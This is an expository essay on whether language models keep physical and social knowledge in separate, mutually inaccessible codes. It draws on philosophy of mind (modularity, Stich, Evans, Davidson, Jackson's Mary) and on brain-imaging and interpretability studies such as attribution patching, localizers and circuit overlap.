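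Some later theorists weakened the idea of a module so that it could cover reasoning and planning. The philosopher Peter Carruthers allows modules to use some outside information, but not all of it. One of his arguments is that a mind would never finish thinking if every process had to consult everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that a process can have access to a whole database without searching all of it. The same distinction applies to language models, since a model that doesn't use a fact may still have had access to it.

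Encapsulation is a limited form of no joint use. It affects only one process, and often blocks information in only one direction. To find it in a language model, a researcher would have to show that the model has some information and that a process that should use it never does. For example, suppose a story mentions that the mark on Ben's new car is only the reflection of a branch. The model might correctly say that the car has no scratch but still represent Ben as furious about the scratch. One such failure would look like an ordinary mistake, but encapsulation would be a better explanation if the failure persisted over hundreds of stories, however prominently they stated the physical fact.

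### Beliefs that combine with anything

Isolation can also be partial. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) described psychological states that help to produce our beliefs without being beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from experiments by Bela Julesz, who showed a viewer's two eyes the same random pattern of black and white dots, but with one section shifted sideways for one eye. Viewers saw this section in front of or behind the rest. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but the viewers couldn't report it and could use it for little besides judging depth.

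Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs. Suppose a speaker's language system stores a rule of grammar, r, and she comes to believe that if r is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that he is mistaken, because the stored rule doesn't combine with her new belief. But someone who has studied the language and explicitly believes r will probably draw that conclusion.

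The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onward. He held that only beliefs take part in inference, so he concluded that the states involved are beliefs too. Stich agrees that inference may well start that early, but he rejects the principle that only beliefs take part in it. If we called all these states beliefs, he replies, we would just need a new word for the ones that combine freely.

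Stich's account is about what a state can combine with, so it resembles a graded version of no joint use. The rule in the language system and the explicit belief might even have the same format. His conditional would also make a good test for language models, because a conditional can link any two claims. A researcher could tell a model that if copper conducts better than iron, Ana owes Ben an apology, and then ask whether she owes him one. A model might have the relevant knowledge about copper and still fail. The model would have to answer immediately, because if it first wrote down that copper conducts better than iron, it could reason from that sentence, just as a linguist who has written down a rule can reason from it without any help from her language system.

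The philosopher Gareth Evans set a related condition on thought, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). A thinker who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". Someone who can think that Ana is tall and that Ben is ashamed must therefore be able to think that Ana is ashamed, even without believing it or having any reason to. Evans thought that the thinker uses the same ability to think about Ana whichever property they have in mind.

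Evans applied the constraint only to properties that make sense for the thing in question, so a thinker who can't make sense of an ashamed ladder hasn't violated it. This exempts many combinations of physical objects with mental properties. People are the better test because, as P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959), we ordinarily conceive of a person as a single thing with both physical and mental properties, such as a weight and a sense of shame. Suppose a thinker kept her thoughts about physical things on a map and her thoughts about people's minds in sentences. She might know that someone is standing by the oak and that Ana is ashamed, but she couldn't think that the person by the oak is ashamed without a link between the mark on the map and the name in the sentence.

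Violating the constraint would mean failing to use knowledge jointly on the smallest scale, within a single thought. If a language model produces the sentence "Ana is ashamed", that is poor evidence that it satisfies the constraint, because it might be relying on patterns of words alone. A better test would be to introduce a dozen new people, give each a different pairing of a physical and a mental property, and ask questions that depend on both. For example, if Ana is ashamed and is also the only person tall enough to be seen over the hedge, will she crouch as her friends walk past? A model would violate the constraint if it failed on particular pairings but handled each property well in other pairings. A model that passed might have either one code or two codes with a link between them.

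### Explaining things and understanding people

Everything so far could apply to any two subjects, such as botany and tax law. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey thought knowledge of people was special. In an 1894 essay on psychology, he wrote that we explain nature but understand mental life. Natural scientists start with separate events and connect them with hypotheses about laws. In our own mental lives, we experience the connections themselves. Someone angry at a friend for lying doesn't need repeated cases to know that the lie caused the anger. Dilthey held that we understand other people by working back from what they say, do and make to experiences like our own, and that historians do the same more systematically.

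Carl Hempel raised the classic objection in *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942). He argued that putting oneself in someone's place may suggest an explanation but can't show that it is correct. A historian may vividly imagine why a general retreated and still be wrong. To find out, she needs evidence and generalisations about how people behave. Hempel seems right about evidence, but Dilthey's defenders can reply that not every generalisation explains behaviour. If people reliably craved turnips after a friend lied to them, we could predict the craving but would still want to know what the lie had to do with turnips.

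Dilthey distinguished two ways of knowing, one for people and one for things, but this doesn't imply anything about how a mind encodes the results. A historian also combines the two, since she can't understand an army's retreat without knowing that a river was in flood. The closest equivalent in a language model would be separate sets of neurons that use different processes for people and for things.

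Modern accounts of how we know other minds describe more specifically what those processes could be. On the theory view, we predict people much as we predict objects, by applying generalisations. One such generalisation is that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want. On the simulation view, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed separately in 1986 and Alvin Goldman later developed, we use our own minds as models. To predict what Ana will do, we pretend to have her beliefs and desires, let our own decision-making run, and attribute the result to her instead of acting on it. Similarly, an engineer who tests a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel doesn't need to solve the equations for airflow.

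Goldman drew on a story by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two travellers get stuck in the same traffic and reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked who was more upset, 96 percent of people chose the second man. Goldman found it more plausible that they imagined themselves in each position than that they had a rule for such cases, although a theorist could argue that they used a rule about near misses. Critics of simulation point to behaviour that almost nobody predicts. When Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings, most preferred the ones on the right. If people predicted behaviour by running their own decision-making, they should predict this preference. A simulationist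 can answer that imagining a row of stockings provides different input from standing in front of one. Many philosophers now think we use both simulation and rules.

Simulating other people requires using the two domains together, even though simulation is a separate process for reasoning about people. To simulate Ana at the foot of a ladder with a cracked rung, I have to include the crack in my own decision-making, which draws on what I know about ladders. A researcher could look for simulation in a language model by changing the model's own preferences, for instance by making it more cautious, and then asking it to predict what other people will do. If it predicts that they will be more cautious too, that is some evidence of simulation. The result would be hard to interpret, however, because the model learned about its own caution and other people's from the same text.

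### No strict laws between mind and body

Davidson defended a different kind of separation in *Mental Events* (1970), four years before he attacked the idea of conceptual schemes. He began with three claims that seem inconsistent. The first is that mental and physical events cause each other. The second is that whenever one event causes another, a strict law, meaning one without exceptions, covers them. The third is that no strict laws cover mental events as such, so none link them with physical events.

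Suppose Ana's decision to vote causes her arm to rise. A strict law must then cover the two events, but it can't be a law about decisions. Davidson concluded that the decision also has a physical description, under which the law applies to it. Every mental event that interacts with the physical world is therefore also a physical event, even though no law connects decisions in general with any physical kind. He called this position anomalous monism.

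Davidson supported the third claim by considering how we attribute beliefs. If Ben leaves home with an umbrella, we may say that he expects rain, until we hear that he is taking it to be mended. Each attribution depends on the others, and together they have to portray him as reasonably rational. Physics has no such requirement. A strict law that tied some brain state to expecting rain would commit us to attributing that expectation whenever the brain state occurred, even if it made no sense given everything else we knew about Ben. Davidson thought we couldn't accept such a law without changing the subject from beliefs to something else. His critics reply that two patterns can be subject to different standards and still correlate without exception.

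They also point out that geology and biology have few strict laws, if any. If so, the lack of strict laws separates the mental only from basic physics, not from everything physical. Jaegwon Kim objected that if strict laws involve only physical properties, and events cause other events because of those laws, then the fact that the event was a decision makes no difference to whether Ana's arm rises.

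Anomalous monism is a useful example of how the "no translation" reading of the claim about language models could hold without the other readings. The same events have both mental and physical descriptions, and they interact freely. Davidson also accepted rough generalisations, such as that frightened people avoid damaged ladders, and these are enough to predict what Ana will do. His thesis concerns descriptions and laws, so it has no implications for codes. Its counterpart in a model would be a map from representations of physical things to representations of people that kept needing new exceptions. A badly fitted map would also have exceptions, so a researcher would have to check where they fall. The exceptions would fit Davidson's account if they depended on the person's other beliefs and aims, as in the umbrella case.

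### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson's story of Mary, from *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), is probably the best-known argument that some knowledge lies beyond any physical description. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white screen. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson inferred that some facts are not physical. He later rejected this conclusion.

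Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything, because he thinks someone who knew all the physical facts could work out what seeing red is like. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his example of RoboMary, a robot whose colour vision is switched off. If she understands her own workings completely, she could in principle use that knowledge to put herself into the state that a red tomato would cause. She would be translating from one format to another without outside help.

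Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis say that Mary gains an ability but does not learn a new fact. She can now recognise red things by sight, and can remember and imagine seeing red. Someone who has read everything about cycling likewise gains an ability on her first successful ride. One objection is that Mary also seems to find something out. If she had guessed in her room what red would look like, she could now tell whether she was right.

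Other philosophers reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. In her room she could think of the experience as a certain kind of brain activity. Outside, she acquires a phenomenal concept, a way of thinking about an experience that normally requires having had it. Both concepts refer to the same experience, but she couldn't have reasoned her way from the first to the second. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, objects that if phenomenal concepts are rich enough to explain Mary's situation, physics won't explain them.

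Of these replies, the phenomenal-concept reply comes closest to describing separate codes. It describes two representations of one thing, with no route from the first to the second, at least until Mary has the experience. Afterwards she can use both together, as when she thinks that *this* is what all that activity in her visual cortex feels like. However, the reply covers only experiences, which are a small part of the human domain, and gives no reason to think that knowledge of promises or motives is cut off from knowledge of physics.

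A language model might show something similar with anger. Suppose it can answer any question about what provokes anger and what anger does to the pulse, but fails to detect anger in a letter. If practice with angry letters cures the failure and leaves all its other answers unchanged, the model has gained something like one of Lewis's abilities. A phenomenal concept would be harder to find, because the researcher would need two representations of the same condition and a model that couldn't derive the other from the physical one. Even then, the failure might just reflect missing information, since a model's physical knowledge is never complete, as Mary's was.

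### Two brain networks that suppress each other

The neuroscientist and philosopher Anthony Jack thinks the puzzle about Mary may come from the structure of the brain. Neuroscientists already knew that many demanding tasks raise activity in one large brain network, the task-positive network, and lower it in another, the default mode network. In *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains* (2012), Jack, Dawson and colleagues tested whether this opposition reflects two ways of thinking, one about minds and the other about objects.

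The researchers scanned 45 students while they solved short social and mechanical problems, in equal numbers, with each kind presented both as text and as video. In one social text, a girl called Sue takes sweets from a jar, feels guilty and puts them back, and the question is whether her mother knows that she tried. In one mechanical text, the driver of a moving snowmobile fires a flare straight up and then brakes hard, and the question is whether the flare will land in front of the snowmobile. Participants had 20 seconds for the text or video and 7 seconds for a yes-or-no question. The researchers also included rest periods to tell whether a task lowered activity in a brain area or only raised it less than another task did.

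The social problems raised activity above the resting level in parts of the default mode network and lowered it below that level in parts of the task-positive network. The mechanical problems did the reverse. The team counted an area only if it showed the pattern with text and with video separately. They then looked at resting scans of 396 other people who had never seen the problems. The areas that most strongly opposed each other at rest closely matched the areas from the experiment, with spatial correlations of 0.92 and 0.91. This suggests that the opposition doesn't depend on the particular problems.

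The mechanical problems were harder, with participants getting 68 percent of them right, compared with 82 percent of the social ones. But the domains still differed when the team compared the easier half of the mechanical problems with the harder half of the social ones. Difficulty also can't explain why activity in some areas fell below its resting level during social problems, which are harder than resting. The social texts were longer than the mechanical ones and described more actions, so greater demands on reading or on following actions would have weakened the result.

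Jack went on to argue that this opposition explains intuitive dualism, the widespread sense that minds and bodies are different kinds of thing. Case Western Reserve University announced a talk in which he made a "scientific case for conceptual dualism", and Nick Byrd summarises the idea in a blog post, *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*. On this account, we use one network to think of pain as a feeling and another to think of it as activity in nerves. Each network suppresses the other, so we struggle to hold both thoughts at once, and the pain and the nerve activity would seem to be two things even if they were one. This account of why dualism is tempting does not imply that dualism is true, but a dualist could accept every brain scan and say that our two ways of thinking track two kinds of thing.

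The step from suppression to dualism is the weakest part of the argument. None of the problems required participants to think about a mind and a mechanism together, so the experiment did not measure how well they could do it. The timing of the activity also counts against a strict barrier. The suppression was clear while participants read or watched, but when they answered a question about people, the task-positive network was no longer suppressed. Jack and colleagues suggest that processes in either network may then be able to work on what both have represented. They also cite studies in which both networks were active because the task required people to plan with social information or hold a lot of it in mind. In ordinary life, people seem to connect minds and mechanisms well enough by switching between the two kinds of thinking. For example, someone who thinks that Ben is irritable because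 he slept badly has connected a mood with a bodily cause.

Jack's own theory also divides thinking differently from the split between physical and human domains. Friedman and Jack associate emotionally engaged thinking about others with activity in the default network and suppression of the other network. On their account, detached reasoning about what someone believes or plans uses both networks. Much of the human domain, including norms and strategic behaviour, might therefore involve no suppression. The experiment can't show which part of social thinking causes the suppression, since its social problems mixed beliefs, emotions and morals, as the researchers acknowledge.

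Some evidence also points to overlap. Yamakawa, Kanai and colleagues (2009), in *Social Distance Evaluation in Human Parietal Cortex*, found that judging how compatible people are and judging physical distances engaged a common area in the parietal cortex. Their tasks differed from Jack's, so both results can be right. Neither shows much about format, because even a small volume in a brain scan contains a vast number of neurons, which could encode distance and compatibility differently, and two networks that suppress each other could still use the same code.

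Of the four readings, the findings of Jack and colleagues best fit the one in which the domains use separate neurons, with a temporary obstacle to using both together. Researchers have since used human brain networks as a template for studying language models. To find the same opposition in a model, they would need to show that a story about people reduces the activity of the units for physical reasoning below its level on neutral text. They would also need to test problems that require both kinds of knowledge, like the one about Ana and the cracked rung. If the suppression lifted whenever a problem required both, it would not stop the model from combining them.

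## Whether the two domains use different neurons

Human brains process social and mechanical problems in partly different networks, and Han and colleagues tested whether language models have a similar division. Their study is the most direct test so far of the weakest version of the claim, which is that different units process the two domains. They assembled 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code, 9 on the physical world and 9 on people. The physical tasks involve judging, for example, whether an object will float or sink, bounce or break, or melt or freeze. The social tasks involve judging what someone feels, wants or believes, which of two people is the boss, or whether an act is moral.

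The team gave these tasks to six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assigned each task to a domain by the brain network it probably engages in people, although many of these exact tasks haven't yet been used in brain-scanning studies.

### Attribution patching

Each task is a set of the paired prompts described earlier. In one physical pair, someone points a torch at rough charcoal, which absorbs the light, or at the steel blade of a kitchen knife, which reflects it. In one social pair, Ali either praises or shames Wei in front of the class, and Wei feels either proud or ashamed. The team kept only the pairs on which a model got both versions right, and dropped a task for any model that got both right on less than 60 percent of the pairs. Guessing would get both right 25 percent of the time.

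Patching a neuron's charcoal activity into the steel prompt measures that neuron's contribution exactly. Doing this for every neuron and every pair would take too many runs, because each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons and most tasks have a thousand pairs or more. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every neuron at once. The example below applies it to the charcoal pair, with invented numbers.

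1. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activity at the last token before the answer. Suppose neuron A has an activity of 2.0 for charcoal and 0.5 for steel, a difference of 1.5.
2. Take the model's score for "absorbs" minus its score for "reflects", and calculate how fast this margin changes as the neuron's activity changes. This rate is the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron. Suppose it is 0.2 for A.
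3. Multiply the two numbers. A gets 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so restoring its charcoal activity should widen the margin for "absorbs" by about 0.3.
4. Add up each neuron's results over all the pairs in the task, and keep the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest totals.

A neuron that responds to kitchens may activate very differently on the two prompts, but its score is zero if its activity doesn't affect the choice between the answers.

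On the social pair, neuron A might have the same activity whether Ali lauds or shames Wei. The difference would then be zero, which makes A's score zero. Neuron C might have an activity of 0.2 for "lauded" and 1.2 for "shamed". Its activity favours "ashamed", so its gradient for the margin of "proud" over "ashamed" is negative, say −0.4. C's score is (0.2 − 1.2) × −0.4 = 0.4, so it may rank among the top neurons for this social task, while A ranks among the top neurons for the physical one.

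The score depends on a difference between two versions of a prompt, so a neuron that does the same work on both gets zero, even if the model couldn't answer without it. The method may therefore miss neurons that physical and social tasks share. Research on languages offers only an analogy for such sharing. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing a core set of parameters from six models disrupted every language, while removing the smaller sets that mattered most to single languages did more selective damage.

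Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt. Their method therefore leaves out neurons that detect charcoal at the word "charcoal" and finds those that process this information after attention has carried it to the end of the prompt.

### How much the tasks overlap

For each pair of tasks, the team divided the number of neurons in both top sets by the number in either set, a measure known as the Jaccard index. It averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. These are raw values, so we can compare them with chance. The smallest model, Mistral-Small, has 1,310,720 neurons, and its top 0.1 percent contains 1,311. Two random sets of that size would share 1,311² / 1,310,720, or about 1.3 neurons, which is an overlap of 0.05 percent. (If we drew only from neurons with positive scores, as the researchers did, the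 chance level would perhaps double.)

An overlap of 3.0 percent means two tasks from different domains share about 76 of their 1,311 top neurons each, roughly sixty times as many as expected by chance. Tasks in the same domain share about 300. The top neurons for different domains are therefore mostly distinct but far from statistically independent.

Some of this sharing arises because the neurons for all three kinds of reasoning are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but that can't explain all of it. Even if every top neuron for two tasks were in a single layer of 32,768 neurons, random sets would overlap by only 2.0 percent, and the real ones are spread over many layers. Some neurons probably help to choose an answer whatever the question is about.

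The headline figures are weaker evidence about physical and social tasks than they appear to be, because 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs consist of two formal reasoning tasks. Physical tasks overlap by 12.7 percent with each other and 4.7 percent with tasks in other domains. For social tasks, the overlap is 8.6 percent within the domain and 3.0 percent outside it. But the cross-domain figures include language tasks, whose average overlap with other domains is only 1.0 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for formal reasoning tasks.

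From these averages we can work out roughly how much the physical and social tasks overlap with one another. Each physical task has 37 partners outside its domain, which makes 333 pairs, and the social tasks also have 333. Language has 304 and formal reasoning 520. If we add the physical and social totals and subtract the other two, everything cancels except the physical-social pairs (PS) and the language-formal pairs (LF):

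333 × 4.7 + 333 × 3.0 − 304 × 1.0 − 520 × 3.1 = 162 × PS − 320 × LF

This gives PS ≈ 4.0 + 2 × LF. LF must lie between 0 and about 1.9, so physical and social tasks overlap by between 4 and 8 percent, with a rounding error of about half a point. If LF is close to language's average of 1.0, the overlap is about 6 percent. Two social tasks overlap by only 8.6 percent on average, so a social task may share nearly as many top neurons with a physical task as with another social task.

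The layout of the prompts may contribute to this. Seven of the physical tasks and three of the social ones show the model two worked examples and ask it to complete a third. This shared layout could raise the overlap between the domains, but also among the physical tasks, so it isn't clear which way it biases the comparison.

The separation also weakens as the researchers count more neurons as important:

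| Neurons counted | Same domain | Different domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Larger sets of neurons overlap more by chance, but chance explains only part of the rise in overlap. Han and colleagues conclude that the specialised neurons are concentrated at the top of the ranking.

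### Overwriting the neurons

Attribution patching only estimates the effect of changing a neuron's activity, so the team also measured the effect directly. They took the top neurons for one task, such as buoyancy, and ran the model on another, such as solubility. They replaced only those neurons' activity on the original solubility prompt with their activity on the alternative one, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 when they were in different domains.

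Formal reasoning again contributes most to the first figure, with a loss of 32.0 points. Overwriting the neurons for a physical task reduced performance on other physical tasks by 16.0 points and on tasks in other domains by 4.1. Overwriting social neurons reduced performance on other social tasks by 7.9 points and on tasks in other domains by 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). There was even weaker evidence of a difference in the reverse comparison, where overwriting neurons from the other domains reduced performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, about half the loss from overwriting social neurons (p = 0.146).

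The same cancellation applies to these losses, so overwriting physical neurons during social tasks, or social neurons during physical tasks, must lower scores by about 6 or 7 points on average. That is well below the 16.0-point drop from overwriting physical neurons during other physical tasks, but close to the 7.9-point drop from overwriting social neurons during other social tasks. The physical tasks therefore seem to have their own neurons. The evidence that the social tasks do is much weaker, at least when they are compared with physical tasks rather than with grammar.

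Han and colleagues also tried gentler interventions on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. When they set the physical neurons to their average activity, scores fell by 1.8 points on other physical tasks and 0.6 points on other domains. When they did the same to the social neurons, scores fell by 1.9 points on other social tasks and 0.6 points on other domains. Each set still affected its own domain more than others, but the model could evidently do without most of what these neurons contribute. It may have other neurons that carry the same information.

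### Separate reasoning or separate topics

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so the neurons may be responding to the topic of a prompt instead of the reasoning it requires.

Han and colleagues tested this first with GPT-2, a much smaller and older model with 124 million parameters. It can represent the meanings of physical and social words but fails the reasoning tasks. It got both versions of a pair right 77 percent of the time on language, but only 5 percent of the time on physical tasks and 9 percent on social ones. The reasoning scores are below chance because the model usually picked the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. So the prompts and method alone don't produce the pattern seen in the larger models.

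The larger models reason better than GPT-2, but they probably also represent topics in more detail, so comparing them with GPT-2 doesn't show which advantage produces the separate neurons. If GPT-2 barely responds to the difference between charcoal and steel, attribution patching will detect little in it.

The team also measured how similar the prompts themselves are. A clustering program sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap, and the team scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. These groups scored 0.78. Grouping the tasks by vocabulary scored 0.12, and grouping them by whole-sentence vectors from another network, SBERT, scored 0.39. Similarity of meaning therefore recovers some of the domain grouping but not most of it.

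A regression gave a similar result. Belonging to the same domain raised the overlap between two tasks by about 0.4 standard deviations when the team controlled for shared vocabulary, but by only 0.14 when they controlled for similarity according to SBERT. The smaller effect was still significant. A stricter control would use vectors from the models' own middle layers, where the models represent topics best. The only control taken from a model in the study used its input vectors, before any layer had processed the prompt.

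### Studies that borrow the neuroscientist's localizer

Other researchers have looked for social units with a localizer, a method from brain scanning that compares activity under two conditions that differ in whether they require one mental ability. For theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states, researchers usually compare stories about a person with a false belief to stories about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story involve outdated information, but only the false-belief stories attribute it to a person, so the contrast is fairly close to one between the human and physical domains.

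AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to models of up to 13 billion parameters. The localizer for language worked in every model they tested. When they set the most selective 1 percent of units to zero, the models wrote gibberish, while zeroing the same number of random units did little harm. The localizer for theory of mind used ten stories of each kind. In only four of the ten models did zeroing the units it picked out hurt performance on questions about beliefs more than zeroing random units did.

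*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) also reports only weak selectivity for theory of mind, in a model whose training encouraged a brain-like spatial layout. The most selective units' responses to the two kinds of story differed by about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for hard arithmetic versus easier questions. According to Han and colleagues, that study did not test whether the two sets of units overlapped or whether the model needed them.

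A larger test cast doubt on the localizer method. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Zeroing the units that the theory-of-mind localizer selected did no more damage on three benchmarks about beliefs than zeroing random units or the least active ones. Zeroing the units from an arithmetic localizer damaged performance on the belief tasks more than zeroing the supposed theory-of-mind units, which is the opposite of what we should see if each localizer found the units for its own domain.

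Models may still have specialised social neurons. Localizers select units whose activity differs between conditions, whether or not the difference affects the answer, while attribution patching also accounts for that effect. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few units have activity up to twenty times larger than others in the same layer. Localizers tend to select these units, and a model breaks down without them whatever the task. Setting units to zero can also itself disrupt a network.

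The studies also measured different units. Han and colleagues studied neurons inside the MLP, whereas the localizer studies used the output of each layer, which is the residual stream. A unit in the localizer studies is one number in that stream, and many neurons contribute to it. Even if each of those neurons specialised in one domain, the number might respond to both.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) got a more positive result in *On Emergent Social World Models*, using much larger localizers with 1,400 short stories in all. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, Mia moves them to a drawer, and the question is where Tom will look first. Across 20 models, zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks more than zeroing the same number of the least active units as a control. It also lowered accuracy on pragmatics tasks, such as understanding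 irony and indirect requests. Three of the eight localizers produced most of the difference from the control.

Both abilities belong to the human domain, so the main result shows sharing only within it. But when the team zeroed the same units and tested the models on entity tracking, accuracy fell by a similar amount. In entity tracking, a model only has to report where objects are, such as what Box F contains after a prompt lists the contents of several boxes. Some of the units that models use for beliefs therefore seem to matter for a physical task too. This makes sense, because working out where Tom will look for his keys requires keeping track of the keys. The evidence is tentative because, as Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge, zeroing up to 1 percent of all units is a blunt intervention.

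### Little overlap, similar function

Counting shared neurons may also be a poor way to tell whether two processes are alike. Hanna and colleagues looked for separate mechanisms in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared formal language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with functional ones, such as naming a country's capital or tracking objects. The distinction comes from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). None of the functional tasks tests social reasoning, so the study applies to the physical and human domains only by analogy.

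For each task, the team found a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that could do most of the task alone. They replaced the activity in every other connection with activity from a misleading prompt, and added connections until the circuit recovered at least 85 percent of the full model's performance. On average, the circuits contained about 0.7 to 3 percent of all connections.

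The Jaccard overlap between circuits was low everywhere, with a median of 15 percent for pairs of formal tasks and 11 percent for a formal and a functional task, so there was little sign of a single mechanism for formal language. But when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse held for functional circuits. Two formal circuits could therefore partly perform each other's tasks even though they shared few connections.

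This can happen if a network contains several routes to the same result and each circuit includes a different selection of them. This would not show up in the overlap figures. A similar experiment on the physical and human domains would test the circuit for a buoyancy task on other physical tasks and on tasks about emotions. If the circuit performed equally badly on both, its low overlap with the emotion tasks would not be evidence of a special separation between the domains.

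### The explanation by interference

Brains may use separate neurons for different kinds of task to save energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and this separation would let it keep most neurons quiet at any moment. Han and colleagues point out that saving energy can't explain the separation in language models, because nothing in their training penalises having many active neurons.

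Their own explanation is that separate neurons help to prevent interference by keeping the results of different computations distinguishable. In their example of the detective novel, a model may have to do deductive, social and physical reasoning at once while also parsing the sentence. If the results used intermixed codes, each would corrupt the others.

Learning creates a similar problem. Suppose one neuron helps a model predict both "sinks" and "ashamed". When training corrects a mistake about anchors, it changes the vector this neuron adds to the residual stream. This change also affects every prompt about shame on which the neuron is active, and may make the model's answers to those prompts worse. If the neuron is inactive on those prompts, the change doesn't affect them.

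The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, since the team never varied how much the domains interfered with each other. Interference alone also doesn't explain why the boundaries fall where they do. A correction about anchors could disturb what the model has learned about melting ice just as easily as what it has learned about shame. To explain why physical tasks share more neurons with each other, we need to add that they have more useful computation in common, so the benefits of sharing outweigh the interference. We might also expect larger models, which have more neurons to spare, to keep the domains further apart, but the six models show no clear sign of this. The overlap between domains was 3.2 percent in the smallest model, 2.9 percent in the largest, and highest, at 3.5 percent, in a model with 72 billion parameters.

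If the separation exists to prevent interference during processing, that counts against the strongest reading of the claim. A model needs to keep its physical and social computations from interfering with each other only if it runs both on the same text, and running both is of little use unless the prediction can depend on both. Preventing interference also requires only that the results remain distinguishable, as heat and anger do in the toy model.

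### From neurons to codes

Even if physical and social tasks use mostly distinct neurons, their codes would be mutually inaccessible only on the further assumption that distinct neurons imply inaccessible codes. The overlap between tasks within a domain makes this assumption hard to believe. Two physical tasks share less than a quarter of their top neurons (an overlap of 12.7 percent), and two social tasks share about a sixth. If the assumption held, a model's knowledge of what floats would be inaccessible to its knowledge of what dissolves, and its knowledge of what people want would be inaccessible to its knowledge of how they feel.

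The inference also fails because all these neurons write to one residual stream. If a neuron used for physical reasoning and a neuron used for social reasoning add the same vector to the stream, they have the same effect on the rest of the network. At the end, a single set of weights converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, whether the answer is "sinks" or "ashamed". Answers in both domains must therefore end up in a format that these weights can convert, although the formats could differ before that point.

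Shared neurons don't establish a common code either. Attribution scores measure how much a neuron helps with a task, but not what its activity represents. The same neuron might promote "sinks" over "floats" in one task and "proud" over "ashamed" in another. It would be among the top-scoring neurons for both tasks even if these roles were unrelated, and later layers would need information from elsewhere in the residual stream to distinguish the two roles.

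None of the 46 tasks requires a model to combine physical and social reasoning as the detective novel does, so the results don't measure whether models use the two together. To test this, researchers could overwrite the top physical neurons while a model predicts whether Ana will climb the ladder with the cracked rung. If this changed the prediction but not the model's answers to questions only about her fear of heights, the model would be using the output of physical neurons to predict what a person will do.

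Researchers could look for a shared code by comparing the vectors written by the physical and social neurons that Han and colleagues found. The weights of all six models are public, so this could be done without running the models. If the vectors from physical and social neurons pointed in similar directions more often than those of random neurons from the same layers, that would be evidence that the domains share part of their code, even if they share few neurons. If the vectors were no more similar than expected by chance, the codes could still line up after a rotation, as the codes for heat and anger do in the toy model.

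## The geometry of physical and human-related concepts

All neurons write to the residual stream, whichever concepts they process, so researchers can also compare the two domains by their vectors there. A set of related vectors has a shape. The vectors for temperatures might lie along a straight line from freezing to scalding, while those for the days of the week might lie around a circle. If physical concepts formed one kind of shape and concepts about people another, the simplest kind of translation, a linear map, would fail. A linear map multiplies every vector by the same matrix, which can rotate, stretch or flatten a set of vectors but can't bend a line into a circle. It can flatten a circle onto a line, but then nearly every point on the line comes from two points on the circle that can no longer be told apart.

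### Lines, circles and spheres

The best-known early result comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which found that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. In effect, the model had a flat map, with one direction for north and south and another for east and west. But a map with longitude as a straight axis has a seam, so it puts Alaska and Siberia at opposite edges even though they are neighbours.

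Days of the week have the same problem. On a line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends are six steps apart, although Monday comes the day after Sunday. According to work by Engels and colleagues, described in *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026), models avoid this problem by placing the days on a circle, and they answer "what day is 5 days after Friday?" by rotating it. Each day is a seventh of a turn, so rotating by five-sevenths of a turn takes Friday to Wednesday.

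Engels and colleagues also found that mentioning an early hour moves the vector towards the previous day, and mentioning a late hour moves it towards the next. This suggests that the model uses the whole ring to represent time within the week. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) describes it as unresolved whether the model's representation includes the stretches between the days or only seven separate points that happen to lie in calendar order.

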